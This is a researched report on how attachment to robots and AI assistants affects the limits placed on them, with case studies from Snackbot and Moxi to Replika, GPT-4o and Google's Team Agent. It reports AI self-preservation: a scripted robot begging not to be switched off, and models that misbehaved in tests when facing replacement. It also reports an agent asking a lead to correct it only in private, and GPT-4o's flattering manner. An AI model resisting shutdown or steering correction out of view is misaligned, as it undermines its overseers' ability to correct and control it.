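None of this pushed the robot past its intended use. Leaving a meeting early is a lapse by the employee, but Snackbot was still only delivering snacks. The clearest departure from the procedure was a prank. If a customer was out, the service was supposed to leave the snack in a bag on the office door, but people in one shared lab met the robot and pretended to be the absent colleague, in one case with an attempted Australian accent. One of them said it was to entertain the others in the office, so affection for the robot had little to do with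 it.

Lee and colleagues also found that the share of participants who said "us" or called the robot a friend during a visit rose from 13% in the first four visits to 25% in later visits. But after the fourth delivery, half of the participants began to hear more personal lines from the robot, about their favourite snacks or how much it had missed them. Some of the increase may therefore be due to the new script rather than growing familiarity.

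The difference between the two halves is more informative, because everyone had the same robot and the same choice of snacks. Those who heard the personal lines cooperated more when the robot asked for small favours, such as joining it in a neck stretch, and they built a stronger rapport with it. This is some evidence that people do more for a robot with a warmer character, even when it is no more useful. But the researchers had planned these favours as part of the study, so agreeing to them didn't take the robot's use past its intended limits.

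About a quarter of the participants were unmoved. One described Snackbot as "an ATM that dispenses snacks". Participants also got the snacks free for taking part, which must have helped the robot's popularity.

### The same robot on two wards

How much people like a robot can depend on the work going on around it. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is an ethnographic study of a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot, based on observing and talking to people on site. The robot, TUG, was a box-like machine that could find its way along corridors and use the lifts.

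Reactions differed sharply between wards, according to *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a short account of the research. One worker on the post-natal ward called the robot "my buddy" and said, "I like him. I like him a lot." Staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying, and the robot could not detect whether it had arrived at a good time.

Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, attributes the difference to how each ward worked. Staff on the post-natal ward had fewer emergencies and fewer tasks to juggle. A maintenance worker was always available to load linen onto the robot because the job did not also involve moving patients. The robot fitted into that routine, and the team came to see it as a useful and necessary colleague.

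So the staff's fondness seems to have depended at least partly on how well the robot fitted their work. If a ward where the robot fitted well also found more jobs for it, it would be hard to tell whether liking or usefulness was the reason, as it was with the payroll clerks. The wards differed in other ways too, and staff caring for newborns may be more cheerful towards a passing robot than staff caring for people with cancer. A fairer test would compare nurses on the same ward who differ in how much they like the robot but find it equally useful.

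### Moxi's social lap

The hospital robot Moxi's job did expand because people were fond of it, but its vendor, Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, made the change. The company designed Moxi to save nurses from running errands, such as taking a kit of supplies to a newly cleaned room. It also made the robot cute, with eyes that could turn into hearts.

Boing Boing quotes a Fast Company article by Katharine Schwab about the early trials of the robot Moxi. Patients asked for selfies with the robot, and one child wrote to the company to ask where Moxi lived. The company then had the robot tour the floor every hour, showing its heart eyes to the people it met. Andrea Thomaz, one of the company's founders, said that this "social lap" between tasks let Moxi talk to "her fans". Boing Boing's summary describes the lap as "hour-long", but Schwab's article mentions only how often it happened.

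Nurses warmed to Moxi too. Thomaz said that some who had found it creepy were greeting it with "Hey Moxi, hey girl" within two or three weeks. But the enthusiasm that Schwab connects with the lap came mainly from patients, who were not the robot's end users and had no authority over what it did.

The lap is evidence that affection can widen a tool's purpose, but not that it makes people break rules, because the vendor was entitled to change its own product. The change may still not have suited a hospital, since a ward might restrict photographs or want its corridors clear. Diligent also had a commercial reason to please the robot's fans, as it was about to offer Moxi to more hospitals. The account of how much people loved the robot comes largely from Diligent's co-founder.

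*Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020), a report for the American Nurses Association, examined pilots of Moxi at three Texas hospitals, in a project on which the association collaborated with Diligent. It lists the robot's tasks at each hospital, which included delivering water and linen, carrying specimens to the laboratory, and checking that the sign outside a patient's door matched the patient's recorded fall risk. The social lap is not on any of the lists. Perhaps the robot didn't make the lap in those pilots, or perhaps nobody thought of it as a task. In the second case, a hospital auditing the robot's work from such a list would have missed the lap.

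The report also suggests that usefulness mattered more to staff than affection did. Tietze and McBride sorted 119 staff comments into 33 themes, of which seven were about the robot's good performance and only two were about a positive emotional response. The emotional responses were not all affection either. One example was pride that the hospital had chosen the unit to test a new technology. At the Houston hospital, Moxi's average number of deliveries grew over the four weeks, and so did the number of items it brought from a wish list staff had helped draw up. Nurses might well ask for more from a robot that brings what they need, however they feel about it.

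Later, hospitals openly gave Moxi wider duties. Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, advertises that its two Moxis can collect items from the gift shop for patients and that staff enjoy having them around. ChristianaCare, a health system in Delaware, began a three-year pilot in 2022 and used three robots across more than 80 inpatient units, according to its *Charting nurse led innovation*.

Thomaz told WHYY's *'I'm mesmerized'* that she wanted patients' electronic records to trigger the robot's tasks automatically, to save nurses the effort of asking. In the Texas pilots, two hospitals had instead passed on reports with patients' identities removed. Connecting the robot to the records would expand its access much more than letting it do a lap of the ward.

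More recent fieldwork suggests that many nurses have had little chance to become attached to a robot. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), an engineer observed nursing staff at a large medical centre in New England for 53 hours, mostly in 2023. The researchers had planned to study both how nurses used robots and what stood in the way, but they saw so few robots in use that they concentrated on the obstacles and counted 78. They concluded that robots are currently best suited to background jobs. They did not measure nurses' affection for robots.

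### Switching a robot off

In a few experiments, researchers have varied a robot's behavior while keeping its usefulness roughly the same, then asked people to switch it off. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had participants play a cooperative game with the iCat, a Philips robot. The researchers varied how intelligent its suggestions were and how agreeable its manner was. Participants hesitated about three times as long before switching off an intelligent, agreeable robot.

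Bartneck and colleagues used people's hesitation to switch off a robot to measure how alive it seemed, which is closer to anthropomorphism than to affection. People may also hesitate because a clever robot is useful. IEEE Spectrum's *Good news humans have trouble killing robots* emphasises the effect of a robot begging to stay on, but the experiment did not test what difference the begging made.

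The German team of Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested that directly in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, analysing data from 85 people, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two conversation styles. In the social version, the robot joked and talked about itself, and said it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the functional version, it only acknowledged each answer and moved on.

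A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected: "No! Please do not switch me off!" It added that it was scared of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. The style of conversation did not significantly affect that choice.

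Those who did switch it off took the following average times to press the button:

| Style of conversation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The longest delay followed the less friendly conversation. The researchers think a sudden plea from a robot that had been businesslike confused people, who needed time to make sense of it. Times in that group also varied greatly, so a few very slow participants may have raised the average considerably.

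When the robot stayed silent, friendliness made no significant difference to the delay. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the effect of agreeableness that Bartneck and colleagues had found, though it used a different robot and did not vary how intelligent the robot seemed.

Horstmann and colleagues also measured how much people liked the robot. People who had the social conversation liked it more, and this liking led them to feel somewhat more stress after deciding whether to switch it off. But the researchers found no sign that liking the robot made people hesitate longer.

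That result has weaknesses. Participants rated how likeable the robot was only after deciding what to do with it, so the decision may have influenced the rating. The average rating was also about 4.5 out of 5, so there were few people who disliked the robot to compare with the rest. And people probably feel much less for a robot after ten minutes than a soldier does after four months.

Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight felt sorry for it, six did not want to act against its will, three said the choice was theirs, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. Pity does not necessarily mean fondness, since people can pity a stranger. Briggs and Scheutz's *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* also found that a robot's protests influenced how people behaved.

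A few seconds' hesitation would rarely matter at work because most shutdowns can wait, though a ten-second delay could matter in an emergency stop. Leaving the robot on is more serious, because an employer might need it off for a repair or because its contract has ended. But 70% of the people who heard the plea switched the robot off, even though nobody had given them a reason to.

People are also much less hesitant when someone in authority insists. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bartneck and others that repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the victim. All the participants gave it what they believed was the maximum electric shock, although they were uncomfortable and showed compassion for it. In another study, everyone told to destroy a small robot with a hammer did so. A manager who orders a team to retire its favourite robot can probably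 expect the team to complain but comply. It is harder to predict what an employee would do when working alone with a robot that asks to stay on, if nobody checks that the shutdown rule is followed.

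## What happens when a vendor changes a chatbot that people are attached to?

In those experiments, one person in a room decided whether to switch off one robot, whereas a vendor can change a chatbot for all its users overnight. Many of them find out only when the replies sound different. If enough users are attached to the old version, the vendor may have trouble keeping the change in place.

### From practical help to company

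For *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) collected the latest 500 posts, with comments, from each of 11 Reddit communities. Four of these are for people who use AI companions or characters, and the rest cover mental health, religion, spirituality and the future of AI. The researchers discarded unrelated posts and read the remaining 5,370 for recurring themes. They grouped these themes by the three needs in self-determination theory, a theory of motivation: relatedness (closeness to others), competence (coping with problems) and autonomy (living by one's own values).

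Users often describe practical help and company in the same post. One user, already in therapy, turned to a chatbot for advice on anxiety and drinking, and found its characters kind. The researchers paraphrased this user's post as "I depend on it and hope it never changes." Another, who worked odd hours and usually came home to nobody, began looking forward to getting home to chat.

The study doesn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show that the advice came first, and hardly any of these communities are about work. Still, someone who gets a kind answer about a difficult email could plausibly bring the next problem to the chatbot instead of a friend, and eventually open it without having a problem to discuss.

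The posts also suggest how an attached user might experience a vendor's limit. One person was crying to an AI character when it switched to generic crisis messages, which felt impersonal and made things worse. Vendors add such messages to protect people in distress, but this user wanted that character to listen.

### Replika in February 2023

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when Luka changed its chatbot, Replika. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. It gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

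Luka tightened Replika's age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, worldwide without warning users. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original Replika.

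Luka lifted the new limit on the chatbot's character after seven weeks for existing users, but kept it for new users, who had not known the earlier version. According to Boles, Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and still bans the app.

### Measuring the grief

De Freitas and colleagues wanted to know whether users felt something like bereavement or only annoyance at losing a product. They asked 120 Replika users, recruited with help from the company's chief executive, to imagine permanently losing Replika and various other things. Participants rated on a 100-point scale whether they would mourn each one and whether life would have less meaning without it. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. On separate questions about disappointment and frustration, Replika scored no higher than a favourite app or car.

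The researchers then looked at the actual update, using 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Positive and negative posts were about equally common before the update, but afterwards there were 141 negative posts a day and 60 positive ones. The researchers found no such change in the same weeks of 2022, or around another Replika update in June 2023. They also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad, and found that 65 did express sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

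These posts can't separate grief for a companion from anger about losing a feature that people had paid for. An experiment with 320 users of companion apps comes closer. The researchers asked some of them to imagine an update that made their companion cold and uninterested but left it otherwise the same, and others to imagine one that changed nothing. They told half of each group that they could return to the old version. Average mourning, again out of 100, was as follows:

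| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return helped people whose companion had turned cold, though they still mourned far more than those whose companion had not changed. The option seems to have unsettled the latter group, perhaps because they wondered why the company was offering it.

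Even an improvement can cause some grief. In a further experiment, average mourning rose from 14 to 21 when an update made the companion better at understanding language, and to 40 when the update also let it love hundreds of other users at once. Participants only imagined these updates, and people do not always predict their feelings well.

The study that Boles covered in September 2026 is a later paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. De Freitas led both projects and both use the Replika update, so they should not count as two independent findings about it. But the later paper covers 54,861 Reddit posts and adds a second event, ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025.

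Between the 30 days before each update and the 30 days after, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. The daily averages in the earlier paper imply a smaller rise for Replika, from about 25% to 38%, so the size of the rise seems to depend on which posts the researchers used and how they classified them. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, as did about 15% of the ChatGPT ones. These figures are based on the wording of posts rather than on diagnoses, and people who post in such communities are probably keener users than most.

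The ChatGPT result matters more for workplaces, because OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant and not as a companion.

### GPT-4o leaves and comes back

OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, and many users came to love its warm, chatty manner. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made the model flatter people too much. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o away from most ChatGPT users. The new model was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

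Users began protesting within hours of OpenAI replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. A student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

By Sunday 10 August, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. Two days later, GPT-4o was available to all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* adds that Altman promised plenty of notice before removing it again and planned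 to make GPT-5 warmer. Heath (2025) reported in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the "level of attachment" had surprised him.

In late September users noticed that a different model sometimes answered when they discussed emotional or sensitive subjects with GPT-4o, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article on the campaign to save the model by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Turley said the switching was a safety measure. Users started another petition, but this time OpenAI did not give way and continued the practice.

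### Retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users only 15 days' notice. The company said it had previously restored the model because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said it had since improved the personality of newer models and let users adjust their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

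Campaigners disputed what the 0.1% figure meant. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, and ChatGPT kept switching subscribers to GPT-5, so they had to switch back. If one user in twenty could choose GPT-4o, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the choice, which is still a small minority.

OpenAI kept to its date. For *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, Semafor spoke to four people with AI companions about losing a chatbot or living with one. One, a single mother, considered herself married to her chatbot and was working with a therapist to cut her use from 15 hours a day to eight. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The main petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October, according to 量子位, and OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's later demands.

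Those demands had shrunk. Campaigners first wanted the model back, then wanted OpenAI to stop substituting another model for it. In 2026 some asked the company to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. In July one coalition added that OpenAI should at least promise not to delete the weights.

Software companies can still build GPT-4o into their products through OpenAI's API, the service that connects a model to other programs. That access ends on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

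Some users try to recover a companion themselves. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. It describes people writing instructions to steer a companion back after a model update derailed its behaviour. Some users may therefore restore a chatbot's old character after a vendor changes the default.

### What vendors promise about old models

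Anthropic has made the most detailed promises. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use when retiring it, and to record any preferences the model expresses.

Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. One is users' feelings, which it describes in milder terms than attachment, saying that retirement has costs for "users who value specific models" even when newer ones are more capable. The others are that some models have behaved badly in tests when faced with replacement, that researchers want to study old models, and, most speculatively, that models might have interests of their own. After a trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the company also published advice for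 users moving to a new model.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives as one reason that the model was "beloved by many users". The company has not promised to do the same for other models, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with their number.

Storing a model's weights is much cheaper, but it doesn't restore users' access to the model. Anthropic has continued to withdraw models from its API on schedule. In *Model deprecations*, the company promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, and lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retired on 30 November 2026 and Claude Opus 4.5 as due to retire on 22 January 2027.

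OpenAI has promised notice before it retires models, and it now gives developers about six months for several models in its API. But it has not publicly promised to preserve GPT-4o's weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving its models' weights. By July 2026, the GPT-4o campaigners had scaled back their request to the same commitment from OpenAI.

### Was it attachment that made the vendors give way?

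Attachment could weaken limits by making them harder for vendors to enforce. When a vendor restricts how a chatbot behaves, attached users protest, cancel their subscriptions and talk to journalists. The vendor may then delay, soften or reverse the change. Luka reversed its change for existing users. OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT by six months and made its successors warmer.

Replika is the clearer case, because Luka had set a new limit on how the chatbot could behave. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o was partly an ordinary product replacement, since retiring old models can save vendors money. Switching sensitive conversations to a different model was more plainly a limit, and OpenAI kept doing it despite objections from many of the same users.

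Lost revenue may explain the reversals just as well. After Replika's update, posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, while posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, links GPT-4o's return to people leaving, and OpenAI restored the model only for paying users. But users may cancel because they are attached, so the two explanations are hard to separate. It would help to compare these updates with a change that drove away as many subscribers for reasons other than attachment, such as a price rise, and see whether the vendor reversed it as quickly.

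The 2026 retirement suggests that the number of attached users matters more to a vendor than how strongly they feel. The people at the vigil were about as devoted as those who protested in August, but by OpenAI's count very few people still used the model.

Complaints about quality also contributed to the backlash against GPT-5. *Fortune* published two different explanations within a week. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, blamed the router, a component that decides which model answers each question. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, attributed GPT-4o's return to anger about the new model's colder persona. Altman also raised subscribers' usage limits for GPT-5's reasoning mode, which would not have helped users who were grieving for GPT-4o.

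The best evidence on what protesters wanted comes from *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), an analysis of 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and about 6% did both. One user, whose companion was named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to their creative business.

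These percentages come from posts in a campaign to save GPT-4o, so they probably overstate how common attachment was among people who disliked GPT-5. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and 59% of the posts fit none of Lai's categories.

Lai also tested whether people were protesting about having no choice. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. They were not significantly more likely to use the language of friendship or grief. The finding is tentative, because much of the difference came from 31 posts with strong words such as "forced", but it suggests that an abrupt change would have angered some people who had no particular fondness for the model.

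De Freitas and colleagues' experiment gives the strongest reason to think that attachment matters in its own right, because the imagined companion became colder but kept all its other abilities. But the experiment measured users' grief, not how vendors make decisions. The only evidence about those decisions is their timing and the companies' own explanations. Altman and Turley both mentioned people's feelings about GPT-4o when they brought it back. This is some evidence that attachment influenced the decision, although a company that is losing subscribers would prefer to say that people love its product.

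Reversing a change may also encourage the next protest. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, summarises an MIT Media Lab paper based on posts from five communities of chatbot users. According to the forum post, people may become stuck trying to restore the old personality when a loss seems reversible. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 was the campaign's only victory, and users may have learned from it that enough pressure could bring the model back again.

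### When the employer chooses the model

An employee who misses an old model usually can't cancel the subscription, because the employer holds it. That removes much of the pressure that worked on Luka and OpenAI. One post in Lai's collection reads, "I lost Solace today. I am stuck on a teams account". Subscribers with their own accounts got GPT-4o back within days, but this user depended on whoever ran the team's account.

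According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, customers whose workflows rely on an older model can use it in ChatGPT for a limited period, but only if an administrator switches it on. A worker who wants an older model because she is fond of it would have to persuade the administrator, and would probably have more success saying that her templates had stopped working. This makes it hard for an employer to know how much of the demand for an old model comes from attachment.

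Workplaces got more time when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but apparently for practical reasons. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use it inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular jobs, until 3 April 2026, seven weeks longer than individual subscribers. OpenAI would automatically move any Custom GPT still using a retired model to the closest newer one.

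An assistant can therefore change character at work without anyone there deciding that it should. Suppose a vendor retired the model behind Pip, the payroll clerks' scheduler. The vendor would probably notify the software company or the IT department, and the clerks would find out when Pip stopped making jokes. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes that people judge whether a changed machine is still the same one partly by its manner and their shared history with it. The theory is about robots that people live with for years, and nobody has fully tested it. If it also holds for office software, keeping the name and the calendar might not convince the clerks that this was still Pip.

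If they did mind, they would have less power than Replika's users to make the vendor reverse the change, but they could write instructions to bring back Pip's old manner. They could also find the old model on a personal account and paste the rota into it. That would take company data outside the approved tool, and the employer would be less likely to notice it than forty complaints to the IT department. No study here has measured how often workers do this after an update. To find out, an employer would have to look at what staff used in the weeks after a model changed.

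## What changes when an AI assistant is treated as a member of the team?

The invented payroll clerks began treating a scheduling tool as a colleague on their own. Some employers now present an AI agent as a colleague by adding it to a team's chat under its own account, calling it a teammate, or listing it on the organisation chart beside the people. A worker may then treat the agent as a colleague because her employer presents it as one, whether or not she likes it. If she also checks its work less carefully, the reason may have nothing to do with affection.

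### An agent with its own account

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The paper doesn't name the company, but everyone who wrote it works at Google, and some built the agent.

Team Agent filed bug reports, scheduled meetings, summarised long threads and turned discussions into documents, often without anyone asking. It also coached people on how they wrote to one another. Because it had its own account, teams could give it access to folders and code as they would for a new colleague. An administrator in each team chose what the agent could read by default, and it could not read messages or documents tagged #NoAgent.

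The developers instructed the agent to be friendly and sociable because they wanted people to engage with it as a teammate, not just a tool. So users who called it a colleague or credited it with feelings were partly doing what the design encouraged, and no limit on the agent's character prevented this. Similarly, people confided in ELIZA after Weizenbaum instructed them to treat it as a psychiatrist.

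The teams and the agent exchanged more than 41,000 conversational turns. In June and July 2026, researchers who had not helped build the agent interviewed 17 of its users, from 11 teams, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. The researchers chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't, so the interviews show the range of reactions but not how common each was. The researchers did not measure affection on a scale. The company's staff were also unusually keen to try new AI, which may have made them more patient with it than most office workers would be.

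### A "soul" and a puppy

One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns and described it as having a "soul" and an "identity". A member said they trusted a sociable agent more than a "beep boop type thing".

The agent had not served this team especially well. It had tagged the team's vice president, who would not be the one fixing the bugs, in 16 separate bug reports. The same team member was relaxed about the agent's shortcomings, saying "it's all learning curve, so I'm okay with it". Gkinko and Elbanna found similar leniency towards a corporate chatbot that employees saw as still learning. But this person's reason was that the technology was new and the company was attempting something difficult, and someone with no fondness for the agent could say the same.

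Qadri and colleagues explain such patience mainly by whether people felt they had a say in bringing the agent in. Those who did tended to treat its failures as part of an experiment. Another participant, who felt the company had "thrust" the agent on the team, resented even its attempts to help. People probably also like an agent more if they had a say in adopting it, so these interviews can't separate the effect of having a say from the effect of liking the agent.

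Several workers didn't want friendship from the agent. "I never imagined it was going to try to be my friend," said one, who added that a human personal assistant would not send emojis or look after the boss's self-esteem. Another disliked its jokes and thought that companion-style interactions would be "bad for society". A third said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." The agent's manner put these workers off even though it had won over one team, so a vendor can't count on a friendly persona to produce affection.

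The participant who came closest to expressing affection for the agent also set firm limits on its use. They compared it to a puppy, which was cute and fun and had a lot of potential, but was "not something that you trust yet". They said they used it only in contained, low-stakes situations, which they called a "walled garden".

The comparison to a puppy may even help to explain the limits, since people supervise a puppy even when they adore it. Another team thought of the agent as a new hire and gave it minor tasks in the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Other participants called it a "talkative intern" and a "failing apprentice". All of these comparisons are to living things that need supervision. Whether anthropomorphism loosens a limit might therefore depend on whom the agent reminds people of. A team that saw it as a wise old colleague might check it much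 less.

The interviews took place at a single point in time, so they don't show whether the limits on the agent lasted. People who have enjoyed a tool for a year may decide that it has earned more freedom. Several participants said they wanted to extend the agent's autonomy gradually as it proved itself. That would be an ordinary change of limits if the team decided on it openly, but drift of use if it happened without a decision.

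Some people were harsher with the agent than with a human, so calling it a teammate doesn't guarantee that people will make the same allowances for it. One participant said colleagues would take time to explain things to a struggling junior, but their attitude to the agent was "you're supposed to bring value, what is this?"

### Telling the agent to stop

In one team-wide channel, an engineering lead told the agent to "stop talking". The agent privately thanked the lead for the feedback but asked, as one team member to another, that they not give it in public. The lead was impressed and showed everyone a screenshot. Another participant took the exchange as evidence that "It has a feeling."

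That conclusion is anthropomorphism, and neither person said they were fond of the agent. But the lead had been trying to restrict the agent, and its reply made the restriction a question of manners. The paper doesn't mention the lead backing down. If others responded by correcting the agent only in private, though, the rest of the team would hear less about its mistakes. Snackbot's customers similarly became more polite to the robot when their colleagues were listening.

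A friendly answer can also leave people unsure whether a limit has taken effect. The participant from the team that had named the agent described telling it to respond less often and getting a cheerful "Sure", then said, "I have no idea where that updated in her memory." People can hold a colleague to a promise like that, but with software, a setting that anyone can look up would be more useful.

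### Limits that failed without affection

The agent was supposed to send unprompted private messages only to people who had agreed to receive them, and each team could keep a list of those people. One worker still complained, "I don't remember anyone on the team saying we accept being DM'd by it."

Qadri and colleagues suggest that such a safeguard can fail because of how an administrator sets up the list or tells the team about it. Every team member signed a consent form before the agent joined, so the worker may also have forgotten agreeing. Affection is an unlikely explanation in either case, because this worker disliked the agent's jokes and wanted something impersonal. An administrator who was fond of the agent might have put too many names on the list, but nothing in the interviews suggests this.

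Another participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted a link to the poster. The team had given the agent a colleague's access to the folder, so it stayed within its permissions, but it broke the unwritten rule that you don't show people a colleague's half-finished work.

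The owner of the poster also described a "bystander effect", the psychologists' term for people's tendency not to help when they think somebody else will. When a person asked for help in the team chat, the agent replied, and colleagues who saw the reply assumed someone was dealing with the problem. "But really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all," the participant said.

The agent effectively took over answering calls for help, though nobody had assigned it that job. For this to happen, colleagues only had to glance at the chat and mistake the agent's reply for useful help. They did not have to like the agent or believe it had a mind. However, this is one person's account, and the researchers did not check the chat logs to see whether people answered one another less often after the agent arrived.

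The agent's presence made some people more guarded. According to Qadri and colleagues, the agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did, but workers felt more watched by something that behaved like a colleague. One compared it to "big brother". Another felt a "need to be super positive all the time" because the agent might otherwise complain about their tone. One participant described moving sensitive conversations about hiring to a channel without the agent.

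IBM warns of the opposite effect, that employees may overshare with an assistant they are attached to. Both could be true, because a sympathetic assistant in a private chat is quite different from one that comments on people's jokes in the group chat.

### AI on the organisation chart

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these managers, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisation chart or a chart of who does what in a workflow. Emma Wiles is at Boston University, and her co-authors work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy.

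The managers came from a commercial network of experts, and most worked in the United States, so the sample doesn't represent employers in general. The companies that listed AI agents also tended to be large.

A company can put an AI agent on the chart without anyone thinking of it as a colleague. Among managers whose companies listed AI agents, 51% said the company presented AI as a teammate and 76% said it presented AI as a tool (they could choose both). At ClickUp, which makes software for managing work, the chart names each agent and its owner (Fortune, 2026). The owner has to make sure that the agent works as intended, and the agent messages the owner when it needs information. The chart also shows what each agent costs, including one that costs nine dollars per run. This resembles an equipment register, yet a ClickUp manager could truthfully have answered yes to the survey question.

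In a summary for BCG's research institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that leaders expect humanising AI to make it feel less foreign to workers, or to show investors and customers that the company is ambitious about the technology. Fondness for AI does not seem to be the reason leaders humanise it.

In 2024 Lattice, which sells human resources software, tried to give AI workers staff records. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes them as "employees" that the company would onboard, train and manage like people. Lattice had laid off 15% of its human staff, and after an outcry it withdrew some of the AI workers' "rights". The vendor had offered AI a higher status than people were willing to give it, which is nearly the opposite of workers growing fond of a tool and raising its status themselves.

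### Alex and ALEX-3

About a week after the survey, Wiles and colleagues invited the managers to take part in an experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained planted errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budget documents. The documents were the same whatever the managers were told about who had drafted them, and the researchers randomly gave each manager one of three explanations:

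- The manager had drafted them with an AI tool, which they had recently started using.
- ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them. It had reported to the manager for six months and was on the department's organisation chart.
- Alex, a human employee, had drafted them. Alex had also reported to the manager for six months and was on the chart.

Of the 1,261 managers, 857 took part. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813.

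The main measure of how well managers checked was the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager found. Precision is the share of the passages a manager flagged that really were errors. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. Her precision is 0.70, her recall is 0.35 and her F1 score is about 0.47. She can't get a high F1 score by flagging everything, because her precision would be too low.

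Across all the managers, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no significant difference to the F1 score, to requests for further review or to how much responsibility managers took. The differences appeared only among those who had said in the survey that their company listed AI agents on a chart:

| Managers at companies with AI on a chart | Drafted with an AI tool | Change when drafted by an AI employee |
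|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.07 lower (a fall of 16%) |
| Share of errors found | 37% | 7 points lower (a fall of 19%) |
| Asked for further review when it carried a risk | 50% | 22 points higher (a rise of 44%) |
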